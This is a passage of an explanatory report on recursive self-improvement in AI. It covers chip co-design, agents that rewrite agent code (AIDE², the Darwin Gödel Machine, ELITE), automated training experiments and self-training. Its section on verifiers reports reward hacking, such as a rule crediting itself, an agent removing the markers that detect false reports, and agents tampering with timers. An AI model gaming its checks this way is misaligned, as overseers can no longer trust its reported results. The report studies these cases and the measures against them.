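| 18 months | 32 months | 1 | 2 |
| 9 months | 23 months | 2 | 5 |
| 1 month | 15 months | 4 | 46 on paper |

Amdahl's law applies here too, because faster design doesn't shorten the 14 months of manufacture and testing. Halving the design time from 18 months to 9 shortens the full cycle by only 28 percent. Even if AI designed a chip in an afternoon, only four full cycles would fit in five years.

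Companies overlap their chip designs. OpenAI's second-generation chip was "deep in development" in August 2026, before the first had entered service. Overlapping produces more chips but not more rounds of feedback. If each design takes nine months, the first chip goes into use in month 23, five months after the second design is finished and more than halfway through the third. Only the fourth and fifth chips could benefit from the first throughout their design.

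Cost would also prevent anyone from building 46 chips in five years. Sequoia Capital estimates that a 3-nanometre design costs $600 million to $650 million, of which 50 to 70 percent is human labour. If AI did all of that labour for free, each design would still cost about $180 million to $325 million.

Faster design would also reduce how far ahead designers have to guess which workloads a chip will run, which is now years. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that if AI evaluated thousands of candidate designs in weeks, engineers could fit the chip to current models. But even a chip that perfectly fit the models at its tape-out date would still be about 14 months behind when it entered use.

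### More computing power, but late

Waiting for a new chip brings more computing power from the same electricity. OpenAI tested Jalapeño on three open models and found that at peak throughput it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, based on each chip's rated power. Shan and colleagues, whose firm built the benchmark and visited OpenAI's laboratory, report that it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. Most of this gain must come from the overall design, which OpenAI built around language models from the start, because savings of 10 to 13 percent in two units are too small to explain it.

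A more efficient chip makes a large difference to a company with a fixed supply of electricity. Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* reports a plan for 10 gigawatts of custom chips by 2029. At the time of the report, OpenAI was running on just over 2 gigawatts in total. If the custom chips did 1.7 times as much work per watt as alternative chips, they would do as much work as 17 gigawatts of those. The advantage will probably be smaller, because Nvidia will have better chips by 2029 too. Reaching 10 gigawatts also depends on factories, power stations and money, which better chip design doesn't provide.

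The gain also arrives gradually. When new chips with 1.7 times the efficiency draw a tenth of a company's power, its total computing capacity is only 7 percent higher than with the old chips alone. SentiSense's *OpenAI's Jalapeño Chip Beats Nvidia in Power Efficiency and Throughput Tests* forecasts small volumes at the end of 2026 and wider deployment through 2027, while Forkast reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, does not expect the full ramp until the first half of 2028. Packaging may limit deployment more than design does. Futurum Group calls advanced packaging the industry's chokepoint, with Jalapeño competing against Google's and Meta's chips for the same lines at TSMC.

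By then, the models that helped design the chip will be long out of date. GPT-4o worked on Jalapeño's circuits in early 2025, and the chip will serve models several generations later. It will not train them. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not design the chip for training and still depends on Nvidia and others for that. Jalapeño can speed up AI research only indirectly, by running more agents or by freeing other chips for training.

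Like any new chip, Jalapeño also needs new kernels. OpenAI's engineers designed it to behave predictably so that AI could program it. Within two months, they used the company's coding agent to get three models running well that were not in the original plan. On selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts.

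## AIDE² and agents that rewrite agent code

An agent that rewrites its own harness can run the new version within minutes, while a company that redesigns a chip waits more than a year to use the result. The harness is ordinary code, which language models write well, and changing it requires no training. AI systems come closest to literally improving themselves when they edit the program they run on.

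Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, announced one such experiment, AIDE², in July 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

### One agent rewrites another

AIDE² has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a way to score it, and edits the program to raise the score. At each step it drafts a new approach, repairs a version that crashed, or refines one that looks promising. Once it has spent a fixed dollar budget on model calls and on running its programs, it submits one version.

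In the outer loop, a second research agent does the same thing to the inner agent's code. Each version's score depends on how well it does on a set of research tasks. If a rewrite beats the best version so far, the outer agent edits that rewrite next.

The inner agent has to train machine-learning models, write heuristics for contest-style programming problems, and improve the harnesses of other agents. Srikanth and colleagues mixed these tasks so a trick that helps with only one kind would not be enough.

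Each task has a public score and a hidden one, which is computed on data the inner agent never sees. The inner agent sees only the public score while it works, and the outer loop grades it on the average of the hidden scores. This changed which rewrites the outer loop accepted, since about a quarter of the working rewrites it rejected had beaten the best version on the public score.

Testing a rewrite costs far more than writing one, so Weco ran the inner agent on a cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7. The inner agent started as a simplified version of AIDE, which Weco published in 2025. The outer agent was Weco's production research agent, which people had spent two years engineering. It remained the outer agent for the whole run and was also the human-built baseline to beat.

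### Seven improvements in eight days

The system ran unattended for eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop kept seven, the last at step 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the human-built agent's 0.749. Two other complete runs kept two and four rewrites, so the number of improvements varies a lot from run to run.

The final grade is probably a little too high, because the loop keeps the best of about a hundred noisy measurements, and some of those will be high by luck. Four benchmarks that were not used in the selection provide better evidence. The table gives the average scores, with one standard error.

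| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research codebases) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

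The new agent outperformed the simplified agent from which the run began on every benchmark. It roughly tied with the human-built agent on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, where the difference was about one standard error or less. It beat the human-built agent by a large margin on ALE-Bench, but there the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent, so it was not a strong baseline for this kind of problem.

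The weather result is the most surprising because the task, improving the core of a physics-based forecasting model, was unlike any of the selection tasks. The new agent found nearly the same solution in all three runs, while the starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution in at most one. This evidence is limited, since it comes from a single task with three runs.

AIDE² matched two years of human engineering in eight days and did better on some problems. But it relied on that earlier engineering, because the human-built agent did the rewriting.

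Two of the changes seem to matter most. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring program, so nearly all its attempts descended from one early draft. The new agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It usually picks a strategy that has scored well or that it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it continues the best program so far under a different strategy.

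The starting agent also pasted the whole history of its attempts into the prompts for new drafts and improvements. The new agent uses a short summary instead, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can buy more attempts. But these savings can't fully explain the new agent's better results, because it also did better on FML-Bench, which gives every agent 100 steps regardless of cost.

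Some of the new code does nothing useful. One rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a program with a lucky score, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it over the benchmark runs, it had never changed the agent's choice. The outer agent also tried AlphaEvolve's separate "island" populations, which lowered the grade by 0.021 under AIDE²'s fixed budget.

### Archives, and a loop without scores

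AIDE² always edits its current best agent, but the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which each coding agent edits its own code, can return to any agent in its archive. This helped on SWE-bench, where two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, one bad change made all later changes harder.

The system found practical improvements. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, but later ones could edit a few lines. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, compared with 14.2 percent for the first agent.

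One run took about two weeks. Every new agent attempted 10 coding tasks, those that could still edit code attempted 50 more, and the most promising went on to 200. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, changed the search to choose which agent to develop further based on the scores of each agent's descendants. This system also needs hundreds of test runs.

ELITE does without them. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, keep the model fixed and repeat these steps:

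1. The model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
2. It implements each proposal separately, starting from the same agent.
3. Simple scripts discard versions that don't compile or that lack a required function.
4. The model reads the remaining versions and decides which of their changes fit together, which overlap and which conflict.
5. It writes the compatible changes into one new agent, which replaces the old one if it passes a stricter check that its tools and main procedure run.

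No step measures how many coding tasks an agent can solve. Ren and colleagues measured that only afterwards, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro (a harder set of software repair problems) and on two other benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs of each method.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
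| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 |

ELITE's rise from 60.0 to 85.6 percent therefore applies to one model on 60 tasks, not to the whole benchmark. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, its score rose from 33.3 to 45.6 percent.

The first column also inflates the scores of the other two systems, because they used those same 60 tasks to decide which agents to develop. On the other benchmarks they gained almost nothing with DeepSeek, while ELITE gained 9 and 5 points. This is hard to reconcile with the Darwin Gödel Machine's earlier success on Polyglot. Perhaps an agent running on an older model had more general faults to repair, such as the clumsy editing tool.

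Ren and colleagues also tried a version of ELITE that tests the seven candidates on 30 of the tasks and keeps the best one. It solved 91.7 percent of SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0 percent of Polyglot, less than the starting agent. They ran this version only once, but the result again suggests that selecting on a small fixed set of tasks raises the score on that set more than it improves the agent's general ability.

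ELITE still depends on a limited verifier, a set of scripts that check whether an agent works at all. Without them, its SWE-bench Pro score fell to 59.4 percent, slightly below the starting agent's, and it ended well below the starting agent on the other two benchmarks. The model does the rest of the judging and has to predict from the code alone whether a change will help. This is feasible for a harness because a programmer or a model can read a new tool's code and see roughly what it does, which nobody can do with the numbers in a set of weights.

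### When the verifier rewards the wrong thing

Self-improving programs have exploited their verifiers since the first serious attempt to build such a program. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of the field, describes EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in 1981. EURISKO solved problems with rules of thumb and could write new rules, modify them and rate their usefulness. It designed fleets for a space war game and won the game's national championship in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

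EURISKO raised a rule's rating when the rule contributed to a discovery. One rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something, and its rating rose almost to the maximum. EURISKO could produce such a rule because the list was part of the system it could change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a modern version of this. Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop its agents from reporting tool use that had not happened. One of the resulting agents got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect these false reports.

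Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on a kind of task that AIDE² had not used for selection. Each agent tried to write faster kernels and saw only how fast they ran in isolation. The researchers then used the kernels to train three small neural networks. They counted it as reward hacking if a kernel looked faster in isolation but crashed in training or lost more than half of its speedup there. The rate fell from 55 percent for the starting agent to 32 percent for the final one, and it was 39 percent for the human-built agent.

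This measure probably also counts some kernels that fail without any attempt to exploit the timer. The FastKernels experiments showed that kernels that work well alone often break inside a real model. But an agent that writes fewer failing kernels is more useful whether or not they were attempts to exploit the timer.

The hidden scores are the most likely reason for the fall. Exploiting the public score did not help an agent, so the loop tended to keep agents that looked for more robust solutions. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that hidden data will decide the score. Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrites caused the change.

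Hiding scores from the agent doesn't help if it can alter the grading. In AIDE², one task's hidden scoring script failed completely whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The repair was legitimate, and Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But it also means that the agent's code could affect its own grading, the kind of access that EURISKO's rule used.

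A verifier can also do harm by reporting problems that don't exist. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which such false reports led agents to add permanent rules to their harnesses in 15 of 60 runs. An incorrect rule affects every later task, not just the one during which it was added.

Even an accurate verifier provides less information as agents approach a perfect score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores 88.3 percent, failing only 7 of its 60 tasks, so an agent that is better in a way those 7 tasks don't measure doesn't score any higher. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes improvement slowing or stalling at this point, and presents a method intended to avoid the ceiling by changing the criteria along with the agents. This leaves room for further improvement, but makes it harder to tell whether a higher score means a better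 agent.

In an interview with Der Spiegel (2026), researcher Zitong Yang argues that a self-improvement loop may stop after its first pass if the AI cannot tell whether its output is good. Software at least comes with tests, which can help the AI judge this.

### The cost of checking

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how many tokens self-improvement uses when an agent is already at work. They gave agents 194 software and terminal tasks in a fixed order and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. They counted the tokens used to improve the agent, called the "RSI tax", separately from those used on the tasks.

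Three of the compared methods verify their changes before adopting them. Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the harness, and EvoSkill writes reusable instructions, or skills. All three used more tokens for improvement than for the tasks. Verification accounted for 74.8 percent of the improvement tokens for Meta-Harness, 78.1 percent for EvoSkill and 93.6 percent for RRSI. For RRSI, verification took about 61 percent of all tokens, including those used for the tasks.

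Much of this was repeated work. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens re-testing versions it already had and 182 million on its 89 assigned tasks.

The researchers compared these three methods with a much simpler agent. After every four tasks, the model reads excerpts from its recent failures and revises a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it sees at the start of later tasks. No step tests whether the note helps. This agent was at least as accurate as the three more elaborate ones in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and it used 65.6 to 71.0 percent fewer tokens in total. Its success rate was 4.7 percentage points higher than that of an agent without any learning, and it used 3.6 percent more tokens.

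The accuracy figures come from single runs, and some differ by only one task, so they don't establish that notes are better than harness changes. They do show that the expensive methods had not recouped their cost by the end of these tasks.

Whether they would do so later depends on how often the agent reuses an improvement. With DeepSeek on the terminal tasks, Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improvement, and its agent needed about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the note-taking agent. If Meta-Harness had stopped there and the saving per task had stayed the same, it would have saved as many tokens as it used after about 1,700 tasks. That is far more than the 89 tasks in the test, but not many for a company whose agents do thousands of tasks a day.

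ELITE suggests another way to reduce token use. It used an estimated 80 million tokens per run with DeepSeek, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 2,900 million. But it saves tokens by giving up measurement during the run. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined, two of the five accepted changes made the agent worse, and the loop did not detect this.

### Testing for a better improver

All these systems produced agents that do better on tasks, but not necessarily agents that are better at making further improvements. Weco distinguishes between the two. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the July announcement, Weco claimed to have reached Level 1, "Net Positive", which means a sustained series of improvements that carries over to new tasks and beats a fair human-built baseline on a fixed budget. It did not claim Level 2, "Ignition", at which the improved agent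 is better than its predecessor at making improvements. Weco also wrote that it did not believe its system was near an intelligence explosion.

The human-built agent did all the rewriting during the eight days, so the improver never changed. The run was ordinary optimisation by Liu and colleagues' standard, even though it optimised a research agent.

A proper test must change only the improver. The old and new improvers start from the same agent, with the same model, budget and tasks, and the researchers compare the resulting agents, preferably on tasks that neither improver has used. Srikanth and colleagues ran such a test. They put the agent from step 47 into the outer loop and let it rewrite a copy of itself for 50 steps. In parallel runs, the human-built agent rewrote the same copy. Each agent did this three times.

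The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The new agent neared its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. If that difference is real, the new agent could halve the cost of a run. But the runs varied too much for Srikanth and colleagues to draw a conclusion, and they did not test the resulting agents on the outside benchmarks.

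More runs would settle it, at a price. To have a good chance (about 80 percent) of detecting a true difference *δ* between two improvers whose results vary from run to run with standard deviation *σ*, researchers need roughly

*n* = 16 (*σ*/*δ*)²

runs of each. Suppose that final grades vary by 0.01 and that the new improver is better by 0.005. Then *n* is 64, or 128 runs in total. At the pace of the original experiment, each 50-step run takes about four days, so the whole test would need more than 500 days of running time, which researchers could shorten only by paying for many runs at once.

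The Darwin Gödel Machine has somewhat better evidence, because progress tapered off early in the control run, where the original agent made every change. But the original agent was a much weaker improver than the one AIDE² had to beat. The original agent had to replace a whole file to change one line, so an agent with a finer editing tool would naturally be better at editing agents.

Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score on coding tasks often doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement, so they assess that potential by looking at its descendants instead.

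The speed of progress within a run also doesn't show whether the agents are getting better at improving agents. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined, the first accepted change added 21.7 points on SWE-bench Pro and the next four together added 5. The later agents may have been worse improvers, or better ones with less left to fix. Ren and colleagues' main experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they measure how well each version solves coding tasks. A test that could would have the first and last versions each improve the same agent.

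## Automated experiments on small training runs

Improving the harness doesn't change the model inside it. To improve the model, a company has to change the training, but it can't repeat a full training run hundreds of times to find out which changes help. Researchers therefore try most ideas on small models first. In 2026, agents began to run long series of these experiments by themselves.

### Autoresearch on nanochat

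The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy maintains nanochat, a compact set of programs for training a chatbot from scratch. Contributors compete to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in as little time as possible. In March 2026 Karpathy published autoresearch, which gives an agent a simplified version of this work. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent may not change it. A person writes instructions in the second. The agent may rewrite anything in the third, which contains the network, the training loop and the optimiser (the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights).

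It repeats four steps:

1. It edits the training code.
2. It trains a small model for five minutes on one chip.
3. It measures the loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.
4. It keeps the edit if the loss fell, and otherwise goes back to the previous version.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that an agent tried some 700 changes over about two days and found about 20 that helped and could be combined. These changes cut the training time for the full GPT-2 task from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to Schmid in *Recursive Self-Improvement*. This was 11 percent faster than code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. Apidog reports that a second round cut the time to 1.65 hours, a further 8 percent.

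Most of the changes were small. The agent adjusted constants in the optimiser, added a multiplier to the attention calculation and sometimes changed the random seed. A new seed only changes the random variation between runs, so a loop that keeps one has probably selected a chance result rather than a real improvement. But the agent also found some oversights that were useful to know about. adlrocha's *Auto-research* describes a 10.5-hour session in which the agent noticed that one part of the network had no regularisation, a standard protection against overfitting. Skilled people had worked on the code for months without noticing this.

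The models the agent trains in these experiments are far too weak to replace it, so the agent doesn't improve itself. A discovery can benefit the agent only if its developer applies that discovery when training a successor.

### Ten thousand runs on the NanoGPT speedrun

Under the five-minute limit, an edit can lower the loss because the model learns more from each piece of text, or because the code runs faster and the model gets through more text. The final loss doesn't show which happened. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a model of 124 million weights to a fixed loss. One of its tracks removes the effect of speed by counting training steps instead of seconds, so faster code doesn't improve the result. Contestants on that track may change only the optimiser, the initial weights and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step.

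Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which two agents, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.7, worked on this track. They made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. The best result needed 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

The agents reached this result mostly by tuning and combining methods that people had published. In one phase, Prime Intellect told them to try only ideas that passed a check for novelty, and none of these improved on the baseline. Contra-Muon, an optimiser variant that was an important part of the winning recipe, came from a public proposal. The Claude agent read that proposal only because someone had restarted the agent. People stepped in about 100 times, usually just to check on the work.

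The agents also made mistakes that an experienced researcher would probably avoid. They sometimes tried a new optimiser without retuning the learning rate, then dropped it when it did badly. They kept adding components and rarely removed any. When Prime Intellect had the agent prune its best recipe and retune some settings, the result improved by about 20 steps, a third of the final margin over the human baseline.

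In August, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with 18 models and no internet access. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that in the best run, Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726. The human record was by then 2,600, so Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap to it. GPT-5.5 closed only 8 percent, reaching 3,234 steps. In May, when it could read other people's proposals, it had reached 2,950. The August run was shorter and the set-up differed, but much of the May result probably came from those proposals.

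Fable 5's score is evidence that newer models can do much more of this work alone. But the score is a best case, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and the best models stood out because they tested those ideas more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments, retried ideas that had failed before the recipe changed, and removed parts that no longer helped.

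### Anthropic's training-speed test

Anthropic reports far larger gains from a test that it repeats with every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. The newer Mythos 5 reached 69.61 times, according to Data Science Dojo.

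These models are clearly better at this task than a person with one working day. But a 52-fold speedup is possible only if the starting code is very slow. On the main track of the speedrun, which is scored by training time, people had cut that time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half by March 2026, and nobody expects an agent to make that code 52 times faster.

A high score on this test also doesn't mean that a model can do research in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad capabilities because AI systems could get much better at optimising benchmarks for AI research without getting much better at other valuable work. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still rates the model "well below" its own researchers and engineers in AI research and development.

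### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty explain why agents do so well on fresh code and so much less well on code that people have already optimised. They compare the possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple but picks slowly. An agent picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the low ones. If λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share left on the tree is

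λ exp(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ) exp(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

Here *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which they find apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 30 of them low, and per dollar the agent finds the apples it can reach ten times as fast as a person does (*r*ₐ = 1 and *r*ₕ = 0.1 per $1,000). The table gives the number of apples picked.

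| Budget | Agent only | People only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19 | 10 | 19 |
| $3,400 | 29 | 29 | 37 |
| $10,000 | 30 | 63 | 67 |

The agent is ahead of people at first, but people catch up at about $3,400, and after that more spending on the agent achieves almost nothing. A second copy of the agent would add almost nothing either, because it can reach only the same 30 apples. The best plan is to spend about $1,350 on the agent and the rest on people, because beyond $1,350 the next dollar achieves more when spent on a person.

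The agent saves money in this example, but people still find the same fraction of the remaining improvements per dollar. A better agent, able to find harder improvements, brings another one-time gain. For agents to keep improving without people, each gain has to expand what the next agent can find by more than the previous gain did, which requires many improvements just beyond the current agent's ability.

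The model leaves out several things that could matter a lot. Agents also help people with their research, human discoveries can create new easy improvements for agents to find, and experiments need computing power whether people or agents design them.

### What agents and people achieve for the same money

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure for this comparison called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. On a graph of progress against money spent, the agent's curve meets the human line at this budget. In the apple example, it is $3,400.

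METR drew this graph for the main track of the NanoGPT speedrun. To find the human line, it interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which took about 142 hours of work and together cut training time by 9.8 percent. It also had a language model estimate the work behind all the other records. METR estimated that each 1 percent improvement took roughly 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost hardly changed as people cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, which is surprising because improvements usually become harder to find.

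Six agents then started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, each with up to $10,000 for model calls and chips. METR reran their solutions many times because run times vary by chance. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 percent.

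At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have brought 4 percent. The agents' returns therefore diminish much faster, as the apple-picking model predicts, although each doubling of spending on the newest models still brought a little more speed, even after thousands of dollars. Cunningham (2026) had described the general pattern in April in *Expenditure on Agents*, writing that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all.

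The horizons depend heavily on the human cost, which METR says is very uncertain. Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 would fall to $120 if a 1 percent improvement cost people only $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The $10,000 cost is possible, because METR's estimate leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent in a year thinking and talking about ideas. The agents' costs are also uncertain, because experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of them and METR thinks its harness was wasteful. But cheaper experiments would only let the agents reach the same small gain for less money.

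Some of the gain also came from tricks that the speedrun's maintainer would reject. Opus 4.8, for example, stopped training as soon as the loss touched the target. Without such changes, about 60 percent of its speedup and half of GPT-5.5's remained. In earlier versions of the test, agents had tried to cheat outright by tampering with the timer or starting from a trained model, so METR moved the timer and the scoring out of their reach.

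### Changing how the model learns

The maintainer thought GPT-5.5's best change was a faster way to load training data, which makes the same run finish sooner without affecting what the model learns. Opus 4.8's most valuable change gave the last stage a larger share of the training, which let the model reach the target in about 60 fewer steps. This does affect learning, but it only adjusts a schedule that people had designed, whereas a deeper change would replace the rule by which the model learns.

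*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) argues that self-improvement will compound mainly through deeper changes, such as better learning rules. A kernel can only get as fast as its chip allows, but a better learning rule gives more capability for the same computing power in every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent.

To see whether agents make such changes, Chi and colleagues gave them ten research projects, each with a different kind of training algorithm. The agent had four hours on one chip to improve the code. The researchers then ran the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a test the agent could not run. A score of 0.1 meant that the new code did as well as the original, and 1.0 was the theoretical optimum.

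Six AI systems, at various levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and 124 attempts scored below 0.1, which means they made the code worse or produced no usable model. The average is low partly because the scale is harsh. On one task, a score of 1.0 would require a model to predict ordinary text with complete certainty, which no model can do.

Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what each submission had changed. Of the 263 submissions it could classify, 141 changed only how the run was carried out, such as its length, the learning rate or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, such as the objective, the update rule or the training data. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

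That difference doesn't prove that deeper changes cause better results, because stronger models made deeper changes more often. One task also contributed a lot to the difference, which is smaller without it (0.182 against 0.128). The original code for that task used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to solve a puzzle. Several agents instead generated puzzles, computed the best moves with a program and trained the model to copy them. The model then solved every test puzzle, but this method works only where a program can already find the answer.

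From the lowest to the highest reasoning effort, the share of submissions in which agents made deeper changes rose from 8 to 64 percent, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Part of this rise came from fewer failures, since most of the attempts that produced no usable model were at the two lowest levels. Still, the agents' preference for adjusting settings seems to be partly a habit that more reasoning effort can overcome, rather than a fixed limit.

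When agents only adjust settings, they compete with much simpler programs. Chi and colleagues cite a comparison in which autoresearch behaved like a search over settings and did worse than two classical search methods that use no language model.

People also make many shallow changes. In April, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 speedrun records by depth and found that shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a speedup of about 21 times, out of 31 times in total. AI agents were credited in four records, all shallow or moderate, but METR found these similar to a random sample of recent human records. One of the agents found a setting that the code had silently ignored for months.

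### From small models to large ones

These experiments help build frontier models only if their results hold at a much larger scale. A speedrun attempt takes less than two minutes, while METR notes that testing a new training method on a frontier model may cost a company millions of dollars in computing power; at that price, an agent can't try 700 changes.

The nanochat changes passed a modest version of this test, since the agent found them on 12-layer models and they also worked on the full 24-layer model. But some gains probably depend on the size of the experiment. In the session that adlrocha describes, the largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes, which may not help in a run that lasts weeks. The five-minute limit also makes the result specific to one type of chip, since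 a faster chip fits more training into the same time.

Muon, an optimiser invented for the NanoGPT speedrun in 2024, is the best example of a discovery that did scale. It cut the speedrun's training time by 21 percent. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. METR expects methods whose benefits grow with scale to transfer in this way, but not tricks that help only small models.

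The agents' discoveries so far look more like the second kind. The speedrun's maintainer called the changes in METR's experiment "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. Prime Intellect also says it has no strong conviction that the methods from its experiments would scale or be used in real training.

Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closes between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the way to score it, but the agents designed every experiment themselves.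 When Anthropic tried the result on production-scale models, it didn't transfer cleanly.

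## Models that write their own training data or edit their own weights

The agents in these experiments changed how other models learn, but their own weights stayed the same. A model can also help change its own weights. It can write examples and train on them, prepare the material for a single update, or edit the weights directly with code. In the first two cases, an ordinary training program still calculates how far to move each weight, while in the third the model determines the new values itself.

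### Training on answers that pass a check

In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, which Liu and colleagues class as iterative self-training. The model writes out its reasoning for a set of problems with known answers, and a program discards the attempts that reach a wrong answer. The model then trains on the rest and tries the problems again.

STaR still needs people to supply the problems and the answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, describe a system that needs neither. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that sets problems and a Solver that answers them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, explain how a round works:

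1. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one several times.
2. The Challenger trains on a reward that is highest when half of the Solver's answers agree. It loses some of the reward for questions worded like others in the same batch.
3. The trained Challenger writes new questions. A filter keeps those on which 30 to 80 percent of the Solver's answers agree, which removes the very easy ones and the most erratic ones.
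4. The Solver trains on these questions and earns a reward whenever it gives the majority answer.

If six of the Solver's ten attempts at a question give the answer 12, then 12 becomes the label, even if it is wrong.

Training on the majority answer can still help, because a majority is often more reliable than a single attempt. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and each attempt is right 60 percent of the time. The majority of nine independent attempts is right 73 percent of the time, so the Solver can learn from it. But if each attempt is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 27 percent of the time, and training makes the Solver more consistently wrong.

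Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks. When Li and colleagues ran R-Zero on the same model, its average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.1 percent in three rounds and then fell. After ten rounds, it was 11.6 points below where it had started.

### Writing the material for an update

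*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method meant to adapt a model to new information or a new task. The model reads the new material and writes a "self-edit", which may restate the information in a form that is easier to learn from and may also choose settings for the training run. A standard training program then updates the weights.

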